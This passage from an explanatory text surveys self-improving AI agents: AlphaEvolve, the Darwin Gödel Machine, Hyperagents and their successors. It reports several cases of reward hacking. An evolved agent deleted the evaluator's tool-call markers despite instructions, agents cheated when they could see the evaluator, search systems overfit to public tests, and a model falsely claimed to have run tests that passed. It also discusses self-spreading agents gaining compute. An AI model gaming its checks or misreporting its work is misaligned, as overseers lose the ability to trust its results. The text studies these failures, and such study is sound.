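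Deutsch's objection about the programmer's knowledge is harder to answer here than for Eurisko, because a language model contributes the knowledge of millions of programmers. The 48-multiplication method was not in the model, since nobody knew it, but people had supplied most of the techniques for finding it and the test used to verify it.

### Why the search needs an automatic test

Language models often produce ideas that sound right but are wrong. AlphaEvolve can tolerate this because its evaluator runs every program and rejects the failures, even if there are thousands. Relying on an automated evaluator rules out tasks that need experiments by hand, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge. A new drug, for example, may be easy to propose but take years to test. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* therefore asks users for working code and measures for scoring it.

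Even when an automatic test is possible, writing a good one can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid mathematical solutions. They recognized many of the constraints only after seeing early results, so they did part of the search themselves by repeatedly revising the test.

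If the test has a gap, the search may exploit it. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on hidden cases and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points. When Zhang and colleagues removed the AEvo framework that keeps agents from seeing or changing the evaluator, agents cheated in two of three runs, and those runs produced no valid result. Lenat had put part of Eurisko out of reach of its own rules for much the same reason.

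Using a language model as the judge extends the method to qualities that are hard to measure. ASI-Evolve used one for part of its architecture score, including how innovative a design was. But such a judge can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model whose work it is checking, and a long search has many chances to produce candidates that trigger them.

Even a perfect evaluator can only score solutions to the problem someone gave it. Once a program has found the best possible arrangement of 26 circles, a person has to choose another problem.

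## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a user gives it. That program could be a coding agent, which lets a language model read files, change them and run commands. The search can then also improve the program that writes the edits. Since a coding agent is made of code, it can edit itself, and an edit that makes it a better programmer may also make its next edit better, which would be self-improvement in the full sense.

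### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The design in *Goedel Machines* starts with axioms that describe the program's own code, its hardware, what it knows about its environment and the reward *u* it should maximise. While one part of the program works on its task, another searches for a proof that

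$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid\text{switch to the new code now}]>\mathbb{E}[u\mid\text{keep the old code and go on searching}]$$

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the search might find later. A proof therefore shows both that the new code is an improvement and that it isn't worth waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber therefore called such rewrites globally optimal, within the limits of what the axioms can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to pass up some useful rewrites.

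The practical difficulty is much worse. Nobody knows how to derive from axioms whether a tool for running tests will help a coding agent, because that depends on how the language model was trained and on what else the agent does. The Gödel machine has remained a theoretical design.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains one deliberately simple agent. It has a command line and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. Each cycle has five steps:

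1. **Choose a parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It then proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software team.
3. **Edit.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
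4. **Test.** The new agent tries 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200 tasks.
5. **Store.** Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

For the first step, an agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

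$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |

C has the best score, but B is the most likely to be picked as a parent because it scores nearly as well and has no offspring yet. A can also be picked, so a weak agent can become the ancestor of a better one.

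The unit of variation was a whole feature, such as a new tool or an extra step in the agent's routine. The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout each run, and only the code around the model evolved.

### What evolved, and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. The best human-designed open-source agent scored 51.0% on the same tasks, counting only agents whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

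One of the most productive changes gave an early agent's editor a command that replaces a particular piece of text in a file and fails if that text appears more than once. Many later agents descended from this agent. Other changes let agents view only some lines of a file, make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best, or check whether an attempt had changed anything besides the tests. Human-designed coding agents already had features like these, and the language model may well have seen them in training. The system's contribution was to find which ones helped and combine them.

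The route to the best agent was uneven, as it was for the Avida population that evolved EQU. Two agents in the best agent's line of descent scored lower than their parents, but a later descendant beat all its ancestors.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
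| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the newest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The starting agent scored 14.0% on those 50 Polyglot tasks, so the version without an archive made no gain there. That version was a weak baseline, though, because it had to keep building on the newest agent even when that agent was bad. A version that always built on the best agent was a stronger baseline, and the full system still beat it by about ten points on SWE-bench.

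The third row bears most directly on self-improvement. When the original agent made every edit, SWE-bench performance still rose by 19 points. Letting the improved agents do the editing added 11 more. So most of the gain came from accumulating good changes, and a smaller part from getting better at making them. That smaller part is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. The full system also cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed editor, though some of the extra cost arose because better agents tend to be more expensive to run.

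To see whether the changes were tied to one language model, the team put other models into the starting agent and the evolved agent:

| Evolved on | Then run with | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

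Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but with Claude models the Polyglot agent was barely better than the simple one it started from. It had evolved with o3-mini solving the exercises, and its new features seem mainly to have made up for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't share. A useful component can stop helping when the language model changes, much as layers moved between neural networks worked badly until Akiba's team rescaled the signals passing between them.

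The archive also limits how widely a useful feature can spread. Each agent has a single parent, so if one branch evolves a better editor and another evolves a better way to choose among attempts, no agent inherits both. To combine them, one branch has to reinvent the other's feature.

### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't fabricate tool use. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run the tests and that they had all passed, when it had run nothing. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it used a tool, so the evaluator could detect an imitated tool call by finding those markers in the model's own text.

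Over 150 iterations, one lineage improved the logging and learned to remove false tool calls, which earned it a legitimate score of 1.67 out of 2. Another lineage reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. Without the markers, the evaluator could no longer detect false tool calls.

Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic exploited the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and cheating was more common when they left it visible. In the main coding runs, they read logs and modifications and saw no sign of agents memorising answers, even though the model that diagnosed failures could see the private tests.

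### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could change how it carried out a request for improvement, but not how it came up with the request. People had written the instructions for diagnosing failures, and these were about coding. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for programming tasks, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

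In March 2026 Jenny Zhang, who had co-led the first project, and a partly new team tried to remove this limit in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They put two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The meta agent's first instruction was simply to modify any part of the code. The system still kept an archive.

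On Polyglot, this more general system raised the score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original's. Zhang and colleagues then tried two tasks outside ordinary coding. In the first, an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the second, it writes a reward function, which is the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Agents practised on rewards for walking, but the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives medians of five runs:

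| Version | Paper review, correct | Robot reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0 |
| The same, with its instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Solution designed by people | 63% | 0.348 |

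The scores of zero for paper review make the improvement look larger than it was, because the starting agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format. Notes from one of the evolved agents imply that about half of the papers it saw were accepted, so an agent that learned the format and then guessed would have scored about 50%. The useful comparison is between 71% and the 59% that the older system reached with help from people, and that difference was not statistically significant.

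In the robot task, a reward for walking doesn't teach a robot to jump, and the hand-adapted system often produced robots that only stood up tall. Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that made the robot jump.

Some of the code the agents added kept records. One program logged every generation's score and calculated whether recent generations scored higher than earlier ones. Another stored written conclusions, such as an agent's note that generation 55 had the best accuracy but rejected too many papers, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. Lenat had imagined a lineage that kept rules about which changes had worked. These notes come closer to that than AlphaEvolve's database does, because the agents worked out the conclusions for themselves and could change how they recorded them.

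### Whether a better improver works on a new subject

If Hyperagents had really become better at improving agents, their meta agents should also help with a subject they had never seen. Zhang and colleagues chose the grading of proofs from mathematical olympiads, where an agent has to give the same mark as a human expert. They let a meta agent produce up to *k* new task agents and measured

$$\text{imp@}k=S(\text{best new agent})-S(\text{starting agent})$$

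where *S* is the score on test problems that played no part in choosing the best agent. They kept the meta agent fixed during this test, so that the measure would reflect the skill it arrived with.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |
| Both, from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 |

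A meta agent that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards was also useful for grading mathematics, and almost none of the benefit came from the task agent that came with it. This is the best evidence so far that a self-modifying system can improve how it improves.

The long-run benefit of the better improver is less clear. Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent evolve as well and ran the system for 200 iterations. Starting from scratch produced a score of 0.61, and starting from the transferred agents produced 0.64, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience therefore seems to have sped up early progress without clearly raising the final score. A third run, which began with a transferred meta agent and a grader designed by people, reached 0.70, compared with 0.67 for that grader alone.

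Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The agents could not change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Being able to edit everything else doesn't guarantee good results. In the AEvo team's experiment on reducing clock cycles, Hyperagents did worse than an ordinary coding agent working alone.

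### Choosing parents by their descendants

Other successors changed which agents have offspring and what the offspring inherit. Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in October 2025. They observed that an agent that programs well doesn't always produce descendants that program well, so their system scores each agent by how well its whole clade performs, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

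Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants solve about 35%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants solve about 55%. A search based only on current scores would select A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would select B, because it selects directly for evolvability. This kind of selection is weak in nature, but a program can record how each agent's descendants perform and select on that basis.

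According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with access to the true value of each clade could, under reasonable assumptions, simulate the original Gödel machine. No real system has access to this value, because it depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the few descendants it has tested. It still found better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine on both benchmarks, and on SWE-bench it used less than half the processor time.

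Group-Evolving Agents, published by Zhaotian Weng and colleagues in February 2026, uses a group of agents as the parent instead of a single agent. The group shares its experience, so a useful feature discovered in one branch can spread to the others instead of staying there. Weng and colleagues report 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for earlier self-evolving methods, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. Newer language models account for part of the rise from the original 50.0% and 38.0%, so the new scores can't be compared directly with those, but the comparisons within the experiment favour sharing.

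A later system in this line, the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), evolves coding agents by "comparative evolution", the term in its title. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a problem rather than between generations.

### Why the gains level off

A frozen language model is one likely limit on self-improvement. The agent that evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with that model and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without further evolution, so the older model had limited the same code's performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the program that trains its language model, but Zhang and her first team left this out because of the computation it would need.

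Better models may also gain less from this kind of evolution. A model that already handles long files and checks its own work benefits less from extra code that makes it do so. Zhang and colleagues accept this for current coding benchmarks, but expect tools, external memory and parallel attempts to still matter on harder tasks.

The benchmark can also limit improvement once agents score near its maximum. Suppose a test has 60 tasks and an agent would solve about 95% of tasks like these in the long run. Chance alone moves its score by about three percentage points, so an edit that makes it two points better will usually go undetected. This can't explain the first Darwin Gödel Machine's results, since half of the SWE-bench tasks remained unsolved. That run ended when its 80 iterations were over, and nobody knows how much further it would have improved.

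In a July 2026 essay from Cambridge, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is an evaluator that doesn't improve with the agent. The loop keeps whatever scores higher, so an agent can improve only as far as its test can measure. In their long runs with a fixed evaluation, the search stalled once the population was strong, because every candidate scored about the same.

### Letting the evaluator evolve

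Iacob and colleagues propose the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which applies the Red Queen hypothesis to language models that act as judges, such as a reviewer that decides whether a paper is good enough. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the hypothesis in 1973. It holds that species evolve against one another, so each has to keep improving just to hold its place.

If the judge could change at any time, nobody could tell whether a rising score meant better work or a more lenient judge. The system therefore keeps each judge fixed for a period, then tests it against new ones on a fixed set of examples with known answers, which the team calls the anchor. A new judge takes over only if it is better by a cautious estimate. The system then erases the old judge's scores. In a control run that kept them, a new judge hardly changed the ranking of agents.

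When the judge changes, the system has to repeat the tests whose scores were erased. If the judge could change after every one of 1,000 tests, the system might have to repeat as many as 1 + 2 + … + 999 tests, or about 500,000. Allowing changes only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 tests limits the repeats to 1,023.

The clearest gains were in writing papers, where no automatic test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers judged the results:

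| Writer | Tokens used in the search | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved with a fixed judge | 42.5 million | 21.8% |
| Evolved with changing judges | 44.6 million | 38.8% |
| The same method, longer search | 221.8 million | 40.5% |

A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. One member of the panel was the team's own evolved reviewer, but the pattern holds without it, with the first two averages becoming 25.7% and 42.0%. A panel of language models is still a doubtful guide to the papers' quality, since its members can share the same weaknesses. In the team's own setup, language-model reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. The team reduced this bias by rewarding new judges for catching machine-written papers that the previous judge had accepted.

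The last row also weakens the idea that a changing judge removes the ceiling. The longer search used five times as many tokens but raised acceptance by less than two points. On mathematical proofs, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a prover designed by people, but fewer of its proofs were completely correct (48.3% compared with 55.0%).

Adding a learned reviewer helped on coding more than one might expect, given that coding already has reliable tests. The system reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, partly because asking a reviewer uses far fewer tokens than running a full test. Nine in ten of the accepted edits changed code that the programmer and the reviewer shared, so a single improvement often helped both, as the argument for reusable parts predicts.

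Iacob and colleagues describe these as early results from short runs. They also point out that the anchor, which keeps the judges reliable, limits them to what it can measure. People chose the anchor's examples, so the system still depends on a fixed test, which now applies to the judges instead of directly to the agents.

### What researchers have established

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of the field that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It also concludes that existing studies don't establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. This fits the Hyperagents results well, which show a real gain in the ability to improve but no sign yet that the gain keeps compounding.

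Wu and colleagues name three main constraints: the quality of feedback, interactions between changes, and the need for independent checks. The agent that removed its markers illustrates the first. A change that helps by itself may do harm alongside another, which is also why Friedberg's machine couldn't assign credit to individual instructions. Independent checks are needed because an agent's score on the tasks that shaped it tends to overstate its ability.

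AI laboratories run a looser version of the same loop when they use their models to help build the next ones. They can retrain the language model, which removes a limit shared by every system above, but people still choose the goals and judge the results. AlphaEvolve's slight speed-up of Gemini's training was a small step of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. This doesn't rule out a substantial speed-up of less than double. But if AI assistance were already feeding back strongly on itself, the effect should appear first in a laboratory that trains its own models and uses them every day.

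### Selection without a fixed benchmark

All these systems depend on people to decide what counts as better. A 2026 *PNAS* paper on evolvable AI considers what might happen as that control weakens. In its breeder scenario, people choose which AI systems to copy and modify, as farmers choose which animals to breed. In its ecosystem scenario, systems spread because they are good at getting copied, whether or not anyone wants more of them.

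The paper compares AI systems borrowing code to bacteria exchanging genes. A bacterium can pick up a gene from an unrelated strain, which is how antibiotic resistance can pass from one species to another. Similarly, an agent that copies a tool from another agent or from a public code library gains a working part that its own lineage did not have to invent. If the comparison holds, AI systems could evolve much faster than we would expect from family trees in which each agent has only one parent.

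There is some evidence for the borrowing, since Group-Evolving Agents did better when branches shared what they had learned. Pelleriti's study of coding searches also tentatively supports bringing in outside software. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors are breeding programmes with an automated breeder, so the breeder scenario needs little further evidence.

The ecosystem scenario rests much more on the analogy with biology. The closest experiments are in artificial life, where parasites evolved among Tierra's programs although nobody had rewarded parasitism. These experiments show that selection can work without a benchmark, but Tierra's programs were tiny and ran in a memory that Ray had built for them. A self-spreading AI agent would need to get access to a large language model and the computers to run it, without a person deciding that the agent was worth the cost.

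Selection of this kind would not be limited by what a benchmark can measure. But it would favour the abilities that benchmarks are meant to measure only where those abilities helped an agent spread. Tierra's first parasites, for example, spread because they had lost an ability.
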